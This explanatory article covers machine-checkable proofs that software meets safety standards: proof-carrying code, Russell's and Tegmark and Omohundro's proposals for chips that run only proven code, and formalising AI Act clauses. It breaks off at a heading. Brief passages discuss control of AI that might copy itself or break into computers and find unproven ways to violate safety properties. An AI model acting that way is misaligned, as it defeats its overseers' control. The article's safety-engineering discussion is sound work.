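# Machine-checkable proofs that AI software meets safety standards, and how they can be checked across supplier chains

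## What a machine-checkable proof of conformance is

A machine-checkable proof of conformance is a mathematical argument that a piece of software meets a stated requirement, written in enough detail that another program can check every step. The supplier would send the proof with the software, and the recipient (a buyer, a regulator, or the computer about to run the program) could check it before deciding whether to run the software. Computer scientists have worked on such proofs for decades, mostly for ordinary programs. Some AI researchers now want to require them before powerful AI is run.

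### How makers show conformity today

A safety standard is a published set of requirements that a product, or the process that made it, must meet. Establishing that a product meets a standard is called conformity assessment, which Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, defines as a demonstration that a product, process, system, person or body fulfils specified requirements. In practice, a laboratory tests samples, an auditor reads the maker's records, and an inspector periodically checks the installed product. *Conformity assessment*, a guide from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), gives fire extinguishers as its example. BSI, the British standards organisation, distinguishes assessment by the maker (first party), the buyer (second party) and an independent body (third party). The procedure often ends in a certificate of conformity,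 the legal document in which an authorised body states that a product meets a standard.

The European Union's AI Act brings AI under the same regime by making conformity assessment a condition of sale for systems it classes as high-risk. The law already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026).

All of this rests on samples and trust. Sampling works well for a steel cable, because a cable that holds ten tonnes and twelve tonnes will also hold eleven. Software can behave differently between tested inputs, since a single input among billions can send a program down a branch that no tester tried. Trained AI systems have the same weakness. In written testimony to the US Senate in July 2023, published as *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), Stuart Russell,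 a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, described Go programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human player. An average player could beat them with an unusual but legal style of play. The programs' ratings came from real games and did not reveal this weakness.

A buyer who holds a certificate of conformity can seldom redo the work behind it, so the buyer relies on the laboratory's competence and honesty. If the laboratory is abroad, the buyer also relies on an agreement between the two countries to recognise each other's results.

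A machine-checkable proof covers every input that satisfies its assumptions, including inputs nobody thought of, and the recipient can recheck it without trusting the sender.

### A pump with a limit

Suppose a standard for hospital infusion pumps forbids any rate above 50 millilitres an hour. The pump's software receives a requested rate `r`, a 64-bit whole number, and computes the rate `out` that goes to the motor:

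```
if r > 50 then out = 50
else out = r
```

The requirement can be written in logic as "for every `r`, `out ≤ 50`". A requirement written in a logical language, so that it has one exact meaning, is called a formal specification.

A tester might try 0, 10, 50, 51 and 1,000, see the right answer each time, and stop. Testing all 2^64 possible values of `r` (about 18 quintillion) would take about 585 years at a billion tests a second. The proof needs two cases. If `r` is greater than 50, the program sets `out` to 50, and 50 ≤ 50. Otherwise `r ≤ 50`, and the program sets `out` to `r`, so `out ≤ 50`. Every possible value of `r` falls under one of these cases, so the proof covers them all.

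A proof checker is the program that accepts or rejects such an argument. It compares each line of the argument with a fixed list of permitted inference steps. The file of evidence it reads is called a proof certificate, which is unrelated to the legal certificate of conformity. If the supplier had mistyped the cap, so that the program set `out` to 500, no valid proof of the specification would exist. The checker would reject any file the supplier sent, at the latest on the line that requires 500 ≤ 50.

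The recipient must still trust everything that has to be right for a checked proof to mean what it is taken to mean. This is called the trusted base. It includes the checker and the checker's definition of what "if" and "else" do. It also includes the processor that executes the program and, unless the proof is about the machine instructions themselves, the compiler that produces them from the two lines. The specification is also part of the trusted base, and the pump's specification is incomplete. A request of −5 gives an output of −5, which meets the requirement that the output be no more than 50. The proof is valid, but the specification omits what the motor should do with a negative output.

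Someone who checks the proof does not have to trust the supplier, or the person or program that wrote the proof. This is the main reason for the interest in using such proofs for AI.

### Why finding is hard and checking is easy

Proving is harder than the pump example suggests. A proof is a string of symbols, as Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) point out in *Provably Safe Systems*, their manifesto for proof-based AI safety. The number of candidate strings grows exponentially with the length allowed. With only two symbols, there are about a trillion strings of length 40. If someone can guess a halfway point and look for two proofs of length 20 instead, the count drops to about two million. In general, 2^n + 2^n is vastly smaller than 2^(2n), so anyone automating proofs wants to break them into small pieces. No serious tool tries strings blindly, but someone still has to come up with the halfway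 points, and for real programs this takes insight. For instance, a proof about a program with a loop usually needs a statement that stays true on every pass, and that statement isn't written in the code.

The checker reads each line of a proof once and tests whether it follows from earlier lines, which involves no guessing. Tegmark and Omohundro cite the verifier for Metamath, a language for writing formal mathematics. It is 300 lines of Python code, runs in time proportional to the length of the proof, and can check any proof from the standard axioms of set theory, which suffice for practically all of mathematics. A competent reader can go through the code in an afternoon, and anyone who still doubts it can write a second checker and compare the results.

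Some proofs are so large that even one pass over them takes a long time. The 300 lines cover only the logic. Checking a claim about a program on a real chip also requires a formal description of what the chip's instructions do, which is far longer and is also part of the trusted base.

Still, a proof is easier to check than to find, so the party searching for it can be careless, secretive or hostile without undermining the result. Tegmark and Omohundro would therefore let AI write the code and the proof, but not the proof checker.

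### Three layers of AI software

If the pump's maker adds a trained neural network that reads the patient's heart rate and blood pressure and recommends a pump rate, the product has three layers. A proof means something different in each.

**Ordinary code** is everything that people or AI systems wrote in a programming language, including the limiter above, the server that runs the network, the compiler, and the motor controller. Proofs are strongest for this kind of code. Adding the network requires no change to the limiter's proof, because the proof already covered every possible `r`.

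**The trained network** is harder to prove things about. Russell's testimony describes such networks as circuits with billions or trillions of parameters, set by an immense number of small adjustments during training, whose internals are "largely impossible to understand". The network is a formula as mathematically definite as the limiter, but it is very long, and it lacks a specification because nobody can write down in logic what "recommends the right rate" means for every combination of readings. One can hope to prove only more limited properties, for example that a small change in the heart-rate reading never moves the recommendation by more than a stated amount.

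**The whole system in its surroundings** includes the tubing, the nurse and the patient. Whether 50 millilitres an hour is safe for this patient is a medical question that analysing the code cannot answer. A proof at this level needs a mathematical model of the patient and can be no more reliable than that model.

It is easy to slide from one layer to another. A server with a flawless proof will deliver a terrible recommendation faithfully.

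### The proposal for AI

In testimony, Russell argued that AI providers should have to show that their systems meet specified safety criteria before selling them, even if some providers cannot do so. The same rule already applies to nuclear plants, aircraft, medicines and sandwiches. Russell conceded that nobody knew how to write a criterion that would exclude exactly those AI systems that threaten human survival. Russell therefore proposed basic requirements, such as that a system must not copy itself or break into other computers, and called them necessary but not sufficient.

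Proofs come up only in the closing paragraphs, as a way to deal with people who don't intend to comply. Russell thought it essentially impossible to police the spread of software. High-end chips are easier to control because very few companies can make them, in plants that cost tens of billions of dollars, so the hardware could do the checking. In a first version, a computer would run only software with the cryptographic signature of an authorised producer. Russell preferred a version in which the software comes with a proof of safety and the hardware checks it. A signature only identifies who stands behind a file, and somebody has to decide who may sign, whereas a proof is about the file itself, so an unknown supplier's proof is as good as a large company's. Russell had in mind proof-carrying code, which is software delivered with a machine-checkable proof that it obeys the recipient's policy.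 The computer scientist George Necula described the technique in 1997, and few have adopted it since.

Slides from May 2023 (Russell, 2023) add an incentive by proposing that the software should also require hardware that checks proofs. In the talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell (2024) expected this to create a network effect, with use of each encouraging use of the other, and stressed that the scheme needs no certificate authority. That is true of the checking but less true of the arrangement as a whole, since somebody must still write the specification that all the chips enforce, and an error in it would affect every machine at once.

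Russell said in the same talk that "safe" is too general a specification to prove and depends on context and culture. He said developers should instead prove that their systems will not cross certain red lines, including replicating without permission, breaking into other computers and advising terrorists on biological weapons. The first two seem better suited to proof, because they depend at least partly on which operations a computer performs. Whether a paragraph amounts to advice on a weapon depends on its meaning, which no formula can define. As backup, Russell also asked for an off switch and a detector of violations that nobody can remove.

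Russell is still interested in the idea. Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), which summarizes a webinar from that January, reports that the hardware architects and formal-methods researchers he consulted were "reasonably optimistic". In September Russell objected to a call by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, to slow AI development. The Ukrainian outlet InternetUA reported in *Не сповільнювати, а сертифікувати* (2026) ("Certify, don't slow down") that Russell wants AI systems to be certified before launch, as aircraft are, with a risk of losing control of around one in 100 million a year. An airworthiness certificate is a certificate of conformity, but much of the evidence behind it comes from tests, so one can agree with Russell about certification and still doubt that proofs will supply it.

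Tegmark and Omohundro go further and want a global industry standard for hardware and operating systems that run only proof-carrying code, with specifications that grow stricter as the risk grows. They would extend the principle to drones and to machines that synthesise DNA. They compare their proposal to drug approval, in which a company must satisfy experts at an agency such as the US Food and Drug Administration before it may sell a medicine. The developer of a potentially harmful AI would likewise have to show that it meets standards on which society has agreed, but chips would enforce those standards automatically. The comparison fits better on who must prove safety than on what kind of proof is required, because drug regulators weigh trials on samples of patients, and Tegmark and Omohundro consider such statistical evidence inadequate against a clever adversary. In the talk *Provably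 Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) wanted "provable" to mean that the laws of physics rule out the harm, which is a much stronger claim than any theorem about code and one that critics dispute.

They also argue that no other approach is sufficient. Even the largest computer has finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable AI may find that way. This is correct in principle for a finite machine, because a complete list of its states and what follows each of them would either prove the property or reveal a violation. The argument is less useful in practice, because a proof may be too long for anyone to write down, and failing to find one does not show that a flaw exists.

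Tegmark and Omohundro concede that powerful proof-carrying code will "generally not be neural networks", a claim they call controversial. The inner workings of neural networks look far too messy to verify easily. In their plan, neural networks discover the algorithms, but people deploy ordinary code, which an AI either writes directly or extracts from the trained network by analysing its internals. They expect no loss of performance because they think the strength of neural networks lies in learning, not execution. This is a conjecture, and they acknowledge a difficulty with part of it: an AI able to turn all its own knowledge into code might have to be as capable as the systems they want to control. In a later talk, also called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark guesses that the share of a network's knowledge that can be extracted grows with the network's intelligence. Neither the manifesto nor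 the talk gives an example of a large language model converted this way.

The specification therefore determines how much the hardware rule would shut out. The program that runs a chatbot could come with a proof that it never accesses memory outside its allotted space, because this is a property of ordinary code. A proof that the chatbot never helps anyone make a pathogen would have to cover the neural network and the meaning of the sentences it produces.

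## How proof-carrying code works

The first proof-carrying code also dealt with memory access. In the mid-1990s George Necula and Peter Lee of Carnegie Mellon University wanted to let users run their own code inside an operating system's kernel, the part that can access everything on the machine. A stray write there can crash the computer or corrupt another user's data. The usual defences were to interpret the users' code or to insert a check before each memory access, both of which slow the code down. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) instead required the code's supplier to prove in advance that the checks would never fail, so that the kernel could leave them out.

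### From policy to checked proof

Before any code arrives, the recipient publishes a safety policy. The policy includes a precondition, a formula describing what the recipient promises about the machine whenever it calls the foreign code, such as which memory the code may read and which register (a storage slot in the processor) holds that memory's address. The policy also lists the inference rules that proofs may use, mostly ordinary logic and arithmetic. Finally, it includes a verification-condition generator, a program that turns machine code into a verification condition, which is a logical formula whose truth implies that the code is safe.

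Necula and Lee defined "safe" using an imaginary processor. Before it reads from an address `x`, this processor checks whether the policy permits the read, a condition written `rd(x)`. It makes a similar check before each write, and it stops if any check fails. Code is safe if it can never fail a check. The real processor makes no checks, but safe code runs the same way on both.

The generator starts at the last instruction and works backwards, building a formula that states what must be true at each point for the rest of the run to be safe. At an instruction that sets `x` to `x + 1`, it replaces every `x` in the formula with `x + 1`, because the value of `x` after the instruction is the value of `x + 1` before it. At a read from address `e`, it adds the requirement `rd(e)`. At a branch, it combines the formulas for the two paths, each under the condition that leads to that path. At the first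 instruction, it produces the statement to be proved, which is that the precondition implies the resulting formula for all values of the registers and memory.

The supplier runs the same generator, proves the resulting formula by any method, and ships the proof with the code. The recipient then runs the generator again on the code it received and checks that the enclosed proof proves that formula. If the recipient let the supplier state the formula, the supplier could attach a valid proof of something irrelevant to safety, such as 1 = 1.

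Necula and Lee wrote their proofs in the Edinburgh Logical Framework, a notation in which each formula is a type, as in a programming language, and a proof of the formula is an expression of that type. Checking a proof is therefore the same as type-checking a program. Their checker was about five pages of C. They also proved that if the verification condition has a proof and the run starts in a state that satisfies the precondition, the imaginary processor never gets stuck.

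A generator working backwards through a loop would never finish, so the supplier attaches an invariant to each loop, which is a statement that holds every time execution reaches the top of the loop. The generator splits the program there and handles each piece separately. The recipient does not have to trust the invariant, because the verification condition includes the claim that it holds.

### Summing an array

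Suppose a routine adds up `n` four-byte numbers stored one after another, starting at address `a`. The number at position `k` is at address `a + 4k`. The policy allows reads only at positions 0 to `n − 1`, so its precondition is the following statement, which can be called A:

```
A:  for every k with 0 ≤ k < n, rd(a + 4k)
```

No other part of the policy permits a read, so a supplier can justify one only by appeal to A. This follows the pattern of Necula and Lee's policy for network packets, on a simplified processor whose numbers never overflow. (Real registers do overflow, and Necula and Lee's rules allow for it.) The supplier sends this code:

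```
1      s := 0
2      i := 0
3   L: if i ≥ n jump to E
4      t := mem[a + 4i]
5      s := s + t
6      i := i + 1
7      jump to L
8   E: return s
```

The supplier declares the invariant "A and 0 ≤ i" at the label L. It includes A because the generator treats the loop as a separate program, which knows only what the invariant provides. Working backwards from the jump on line 7, the generator produces:

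```
before line 7:  A and 0 ≤ i                        the invariant must hold again
before line 6:  A and 0 ≤ i + 1                    i becomes i + 1
before line 5:  A and 0 ≤ i + 1                    no change: s does not occur
before line 4:  rd(a + 4i) and A and 0 ≤ i + 1     the read adds its test
before line 3:  if i < n, then all of the above
```

If `i ≥ n`, the routine returns, and this policy demands nothing of the result. The verification condition therefore has two parts, which must hold for all values of the registers and memory:

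```
Entry:  if A, then A and 0 ≤ 0
Loop:   if A and 0 ≤ i and i < n, then rd(a + 4i) and A and 0 ≤ i + 1
```

The entry part is obvious because lines 1 and 2 set `i` to 0 before the loop begins. In the loop part, the assumptions 0 ≤ i and i < n make `i` one of the positions that A covers. Substituting `i` for `k` in A gives `rd(a + 4i)`, the requirement for the read. A itself is among the assumptions, and 0 ≤ i implies 0 ≤ i + 1, which completes the proof. The program's only read instruction may run a billion times, but the proof covers every read because it holds for every `i`.

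Now suppose that the programmer had written `i > n` on line 3, so that the loop also runs when `i` equals `n`. The generator's loop condition changes in one place:

```
Loop:   if A and 0 ≤ i and i ≤ n, then rd(a + 4i) and A and 0 ≤ i + 1
```

For example, an array of three numbers might start at address 1000, with only addresses 1000, 1004 and 1008 readable. When `i` is 3, all the assumptions hold, but the formula requires `rd(1012)`, which is false. Sound rules of inference cannot prove a formula that is false in even one case, so no proof exists.

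Changing the invariant does not help either. Adding `i < n` would justify the read, but the supplier would then have to prove that `i < n` implies `i + 1 < n`, which is false when `i` is the index of the last element.

The same example shows why tampering can't get the recipient to accept code that violates the policy. Suppose somebody intercepts the correct routine and changes line 3 to the faulty version. The recipient's generator produces the new formula, which the old proof doesn't match, so the recipient rejects the package. If the attacker alters the proof instead, it will almost certainly fail the check. If it passes, it is still a valid proof that the code is safe.

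An attacker could also change line 5 to `s := s − t`. The verification condition stays the same, because `s` doesn't appear in it, so the original proof still passes. The routine now returns the wrong answer but still reads only what it is allowed to. *An Introduction to Proof-Carrying Code* (Felty, 2002) likewise notes that corrupted code that passes the check is safe but may not do its intended job. A recipient who needs the sum to be correct must include that requirement in the policy.

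The proof assumes A, so the recipient must also ensure that every call to the routine passes an `n` that matches the real length of the array. If a caller passes 4 for an array of three numbers, the routine reads out of bounds even though it is correct.

### The packet-filter experiment

Necula and Lee tested the scheme on packet filters, small routines that look at each packet arriving from the network and decide whether an application wants it. The filters could read the packet and a small scratch area, and could write only to the scratch area. The policy also banned backward jumps, which rules out loops and so guarantees that every filter finishes. Necula and Lee wrote four filters by hand in the assembly language of the DEC Alpha, a fast processor of the time:

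| Filter accepts | Instructions | Code and proof together (bytes) | Time to check (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All IP (internet) packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or ARP (address-lookup) packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| TCP packets for one destination port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

The proofs were about three times as large as the code. Checking needed at most 25 kilobytes of working memory and happened once, when the kernel loaded the filter.

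Necula and Lee then timed the proof-carrying filters on 200,000 packets recorded from a busy university network. The standard BSD Packet Filter, which interprets each filter and checks it as it runs, was about ten times slower. Filters written in the safe part of the language Modula-3 took about twice as long as the proof-carrying filters, according to Necula's 1997 follow-up paper. The proof-carrying filters were about 25% faster than filters that used software fault isolation, which inserts checks into the machine code.

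The last comparison is the most informative because Necula and Lee inserted the checks into the same hand-written code. The lead over the other two methods partly reflects good assembly programming. The 25% may understate the difference, since the fault-isolated filters had a looser policy that let them read the whole 2,048-byte block around a packet, however short the packet was.

The proof-carrying filters were slower to start because checking their proofs took time. For the TCP filter, faster packet processing made up for this delay after 1,200 packets compared with the interpreter, and after 28,000 compared with fault isolation. At the network's average of about 1,000 packets a second, that took about one second and half a minute, respectively.

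Each proof took five to ten seconds to produce if the theorem prover didn't get stuck. Necula and Lee called the prover "admittedly a toy". When it got stuck, a programmer had to supply a fact of arithmetic, which the prover stored for later use. They also tried a routine with a loop, a 39-instruction checksum that ran twice as fast as the kernel's own version in C. Checking its proof took 3.6 milliseconds, but they had to write the loop invariant by hand.

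### Removing the typing rules from the trusted base

The array proof needed only arithmetic, but proofs about programs that follow pointers through lists and records also need facts about how data is laid out in memory. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) supplies these facts as typing rules. One rule is, roughly, that if `v` is a non-empty list of numbers, then the words at `v` and `v + 1` are readable, the first is a number and the second is another list. Such rules keep proofs short, and a compiler for a typed language can apply them automatically because it already tracks the type of every value.

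But the recipient's checker accepts these rules as axioms, so they belong to the trusted base. If a rule is wrong, perhaps because a compiler doesn't lay out lists the way the rule's author assumed, the checker will accept unsafe code. Necula's later textbook chapter, also called *Proof-Carrying Code*, describes a version for Java with about 150 proof rules. *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* (Appel, 2001) reports that the Java version's verification-condition generator, which was also trusted, ran to 23,000 lines of C. People had proved typing rules like these sound on paper, often for simplified versions of the real system, but no machine had checked those proofs.

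*A Semantic Model of Types and Machine Instructions for Proof-Carrying Code* (Appel and Felty, 2000) turned the typing rules into theorems. It treats a type as a definition that picks out certain values in certain states of memory. A pair of integers, for instance, is an address `v` such that `v` and `v + 1` are both readable and hold integers. The rule that a program may read the second half of a pair follows from this definition, and the supplier includes the derivation in the proof. A false rule has no derivation, so the checker rejects it. Suppliers can also define whatever types their language needs, whereas a fixed set of typing rules in effect ties everyone to one language and one compiler.

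Appel and Felty also removed the trusted generator. Their policy describes in logic what each machine instruction does, and it defines no next state after a forbidden read, much as Necula and Lee's imaginary processor halts at one. The supplier proves directly that the program always has a permitted next step. This is called foundational proof-carrying code because the proofs start from the foundations of logic.

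*A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (Appel, Michael and colleagues, 2003) reports a trusted base of under 2,700 lines for Sun's Sparc processor. It gives figures of 36,000 lines for the earlier Java system and between 50,000 and 200,000 for ordinary Java virtual machines. Most of the Sparc base consists of definitions rather than checker code, with 1,865 lines specifying the theorem and the logic. Of those, 1,005 describe what the Sparc's instructions do. If that description contained an error, a valid proof would be about a processor that behaves differently from the real Sparc.

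Foundational proof-carrying code took a lot of labour. By 2001 Appel's group at Princeton had written about 30,000 lines of machine-checked proofs, and its first published model could not handle programs that overwrite a field in an existing record. The project ran from 1999 to 2005, according to Princeton University's project page, *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*. Its goal throughout was to prove that programs in one language, Standard ML, stayed within their own memory on one processor. The methods proved useful well beyond that goal and contributed to later tools for verifying programs, but the project itself made an existing guarantee more trustworthy without making it much broader.

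### Why it stayed with memory safety

The logic can also express properties other than memory safety. Necula and Lee suggested policies that require a program to release every lock it takes, or to stay within a budget of computing resources. But memory safety has the practical advantage that one policy works for every program, because it means the same thing for a packet filter as for a video game. A policy such as "returns the correct sum" applies only to programs that compute sums, so somebody has to write a new formula for each task.

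Proofs of memory safety were also easier to automate. *Lectures on Proof-Carrying Code* (Lee, 2004) explains that most useful safety properties of low-level programs are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case. Lee and Necula got around this with a certifying compiler, which produces the proof while it translates the program. In a type-safe language, every program that passes the type-checker is memory-safe, so the compiler only has to show that its translation preserves what the source program already guaranteed. This worked well, and Lee put the size of the resulting proofs at no more than 10%. But the compiler can prove only what the language guarantees. For the infusion pump, it can prove that the rate is a whole number but not that the rate stays within the limit of 50.

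To prove properties beyond type safety, someone had to find loop invariants and guide a theorem prover, and few suppliers had the skill or a reason to pay for it. AI can now do much of this work. Necula also foresaw that proof-carrying programs could circulate widely only if all recipients adopted the same logic. A single kernel can choose its own rules of arithmetic, but a supplier with a thousand customers cannot redo every proof to suit each customer's rules.

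Recipients also found that they could often check code without the supplier's help. Linux now accepts kernel extensions in a format called eBPF, a descendant of the BSD Packet Filter, and a verifier inside the kernel analyses each one before it runs, so the supplier sends no proof. The drawback is that the verifier rejects some safe extensions, as *Rex* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2025) describes. A supplier's proof could in principle get those accepted, but for most users rewriting the extension is probably easier than proving it safe.

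### Proof-carrying completions and outputs

Proof-carrying code can also apply to a newer kind of untrusted supplier, the language model. Kamran, Devanbu and Stanford (2024), in *Vision Paper*, propose "proof-carrying code completions", in which an AI coding assistant must supply a proof of a safety property with its suggestion. The user picks the property from a list, for example that no file path contains `..`, which can lead out of a permitted folder. The tool attaches matching preconditions to every function that touches the file system. The model then writes its code in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and gets up to five attempts to pass verification.

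In their case study, Kamran and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a function that appends a file name to a fixed folder. Its ordinary Python version would accept `../../etc/passwd`, exposing a file outside the folder. With the new method, GPT-4 produced verified Dafny code at the first attempt, for about 11 cents. The result is less impressive because GPT-4 satisfied the precondition by copying it into the new function, which requires its caller to supply a clean file name and does no checking itself. This is legitimate and normal for such proofs, but code further up the call chain still has to check what the user typed. The researchers report only this one task, for which they wrote the preconditions by hand.

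*Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) attaches the proof to an AI's answer instead of its code. An authority, such as a tax office, publishes a rule φ that takes the signed inputs `x` and the answer `y` and returns 1 if the answer complies. The AI returns `y` with a machine-checkable proof that φ(x, y) = 1. Nobody has to prove anything about the neural network, because the proof concerns only this one answer. Before acting on the answer, the user records a cryptographic commitment in a ledger that allows additions but no changes. The commitment covers the query, the rule, the answer, the proof, the time and the checker's version. The user reveals the proof only if an auditor asks for it.

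Avni and colleagues built working examples for tax computation, driverless-car compliance and the transparency of recommendations. The rule φ must be decidable, meaning that a program can always compute whether an answer complies. For something like a tax bill, the recipient could therefore skip the proof and run φ on the answer. The proof saves effort only where running φ would take longer than checking the proof. The ledger, which they regard as their main contribution to security, would be useful even where the proof saves no effort. Their method does not cover free-form prose, and it does not check that the rule is correct or that the inputs are authentic, so a tax bill computed correctly from an invented income would pass.

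## Turning a safety standard into a formal specification

Safety standards are mostly prose, unlike tax law, which a tax office can publish in logic because it is already largely arithmetic. Committees write the standards for engineers and auditors who can ask one another what a sentence means. A proof checker works only on formulas, so before anyone can prove that a product meets a standard, someone must decide which sentences can become formulas and what those formulas should be.

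### Three kinds of clause

Some clauses describe the product. Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)". Logging depends on the system's code, so a supplier who has defined "event" can prove that the system logs events. The infusion pump's limit of 50 millilitres an hour is a simpler example.

Other clauses impose duties on the people who make the product. Article 9 reads: "A risk management system shall be established, implemented, documented and maintained". No theorem about the pump's code can show that its maker held a risk review, or that the reviewers were competent and paid attention. Evidence for that comes from minutes, staff records and interviews. Software can confirm that every release has a signed review record, but not that the reviewer was careful.

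Other clauses contain open terms. Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". To write this as a formula, someone must first choose a number and a setting, such as 95% of recommendations within a stated distance of a specialist's, for adult patients on a surgical ward. The Act leaves much of that choice to the maker, who must declare the accuracy levels and the metrics in the instructions for use. An auditor can then check the declared 95%, but whether 95% is appropriate remains a matter of judgement.

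One sentence can mix all three. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, quotes the definition of "learning assurance" used by EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency. The definition starts with "planned and systematic actions" to find and correct errors in training, which is a duty of process. The trained component must also meet its requirements "at a specified level of performance", which is a property of the product once somebody has specified the level. Finally, the component must have "sufficient generalisation and robustness capabilities", where "sufficient" is an open term.

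Replacing an open term with a number does not always make a clause provable. In *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* ("China launches first international standard for AI safety in the automotive sector"), 王 (2026) reports that China is leading work on an international standard for AI safety in cars. Li Bo of China's automotive standards research institute said the standard should turn general principles into measurable ones, such as at most one failure per 10,000 operating hours. A failure rate depends on traffic and weather as well as on software, so a proof would need a probability model of those conditions. Testing is more direct. If failures occur at a constant rate, about 30,000 hours without one would support the claim with 95% confidence.

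Li added that engineers must divide the permitted failure rate among the car's AI subsystems. If the car fails whenever any of four subsystems fails, it is enough for their permitted rates to add up to no more than one failure per 10,000 hours. A proof checker can confirm the sum, but it can't confirm that each subsystem stays within its permitted rate.

### One clause in two readings

Article 12 requires the recording of events "over the lifetime of the system". Suppose that the pump, with its trained network, counts as high-risk, and that its maker has listed the events that matter, such as every change of rate and every alarm. The clause can then go into logic phrase by phrase:

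```
"events"                happens(e, t): listed event e happens at time t
"automatic recording"   logged(e, u): at time u, the log holds a record of e
"the lifetime"          all times from 0 to R, when the pump is retired
```

The difficulty is the word "over". It could mean that the pump must go on recording for as long as it is in use:

```
Reading 1:  for every e and t, if happens(e, t),
            then logged(e, u) for some u from t to R
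```

Or it could mean that each record must last as long as the pump does:

```
Reading 2:  for every e and t, if happens(e, t),
            then logged(e, u) for every u from t to R
```

Both versions leave out the time it takes to write a record, and they differ only in the words "some" and "every". A pump that stores 1,000 records and then overwrites the oldest satisfies Reading 1 but violates Reading 2 at the 1,001st event. Its supplier could use Reading 1 to send a valid proof of conformance with Article 12, even though the pump could erase a record that an investigator needs to explain a patient's death.

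Other parts of the Act narrow the choice. Article 19 requires providers to keep any logs they control for at least six months, which suggests a third formula in which `u` runs from `t` to six months after `t`. The proof then needs an assumption about how often nurses change the rate, because that determines whether 1,000 records are enough. The pump could instead copy its records to a hospital server, but then the proof has to cover the server and the network too. A generous reader could also take the phrase "technically allow for" to permit a log that the hospital can switch off.

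Logic cannot settle any of these choices. If each supplier made them alone, buyers would receive valid proofs of different theorems, all citing the same article of the standard. The obvious solution is for the standards body to publish a formula alongside the text, but few committees have members who could write one.

The same problem arises inside a program. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), a post for the verification company Runtime Verification, gives the example of a queue that several parts of a program use at once. Before starting a proof, someone must decide whether to prove memory safety or first-in, first-out order, whether a request for memory can fail, and which operations cannot be interrupted.

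AI can draft the formulas, but a draft that compiles may still have the wrong meaning. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which an AI agent wrote graduate-level mathematical statements in the proof assistant Lean. Of these, 89.5% compiled, but only 60.5% meant the same as the original. In another study they cite, language models wrote specifications for Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. Some specifications omitted assumptions about the input, accepted wrong outputs or rejected correct ones. Language models acting as judges missed a quarter of the failures.

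An industrial trial also had mixed results. *ESBMC* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026), a survey of the verification tool of that name, describes a project with the defence company Lockheed Martin. Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned written requirements for nine control systems into formal assertions, and ESBMC checked them. The verdict was correct in 46.5% of cases. The trial covered only nine systems and used a model from 2024, so the figure is a poor guide to what current models can do. But the survey also describes a problem that better models may not remove. An assertion can be incomplete, like the pump's limit, and nothing in the tool's output indicates the omission.

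### What the established standards accept

The main standard for software in aircraft is DO-178C, whose European equivalent is ED-12C, as EUROCAE's *ED-12C Aviation Software Standards* notes. It sets objectives for how software is developed, up to 71 of them for software whose failure could be catastrophic (Level A). One is that developers must be able to trace every requirement to the code that implements it. The standard specifies almost no properties of the software itself. Requirements such as how far a control surface may move come from the aircraft's maker. A supplier can prove that a program meets these requirements and offer the proof as evidence for some of the objectives, but because the objectives concern development, nobody can prove that the program "meets DO-178C".

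The DO-333 supplement sets out when a certification authority may accept such evidence. The notation must have a precise mathematical meaning, and the method must be sound, meaning that it never reports a property as true when it may be false. The developer must also state and justify every assumption. A proof can then replace some reviews and tests, but developers still have to run tests on the actual flight computer.

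The savings could be large. Dantas and colleagues cite industry estimates that certifying a complex Level A system costs more than $25 million and usually takes five years or more, with developers completing 3 to 12 lines of code a day. They treat proof as a partial substitute for structural testing, which checks whether the tests have run every part of the code, but they do not report how much money any project has saved this way.

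The other main standards grade their advice by how much depends on the software:

| Standard | Field | Position on formal methods |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C with DO-333 | Aircraft software | Optional at every level; can replace some reviews and tests |
| IEC 61508 | Electronic safety systems in general | Recommended at safety integrity levels 2 and 3, highly recommended at 4, the highest |
| ISO 26262 | Road vehicles | Formal verification of software units recommended at the two highest levels, C and D |
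| Common Criteria | Security of IT products | Formal model of the security policy at levels 6 and 7; formal specification and high-level design at 7 |

Under IEC 61508, a developer who leaves out a highly recommended technique must give reasons that the assessor accepts. ISO 26262 is less strict, and even at level D it recommends semi-formal methods, such as diagrams with partly defined meanings, more strongly than proof. Common Criteria is the only one of the four that requires formal work, and only for products whose makers aim for the top levels. Even at those levels, the formal work covers the design, and evaluators check by other means that the source code follows it. A product can therefore reach level 7 without any proof about the code that customers run.

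All four assume that people wrote down what the software should do and then programmed it. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, explain why trained networks do not fit this assumption. A network's intended behaviour comes from training data rather than written "shall" requirements, and nobody can trace an individual numerical weight back to a requirement. Structural testing also loses its value, because every input exercises every neuron to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage.

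The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) treats the training data as the component's specification. That describes practice well, but examples are a poor specification for a proof because they define the right answer only for themselves, and the purpose of training is to handle other cases. Researchers can write a formula for small changes to an image, such as altering each pixel by at most 1%. But the report notes that real changes in conditions, such as the weather, often have no such simple description.

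### The newer documents on machine learning

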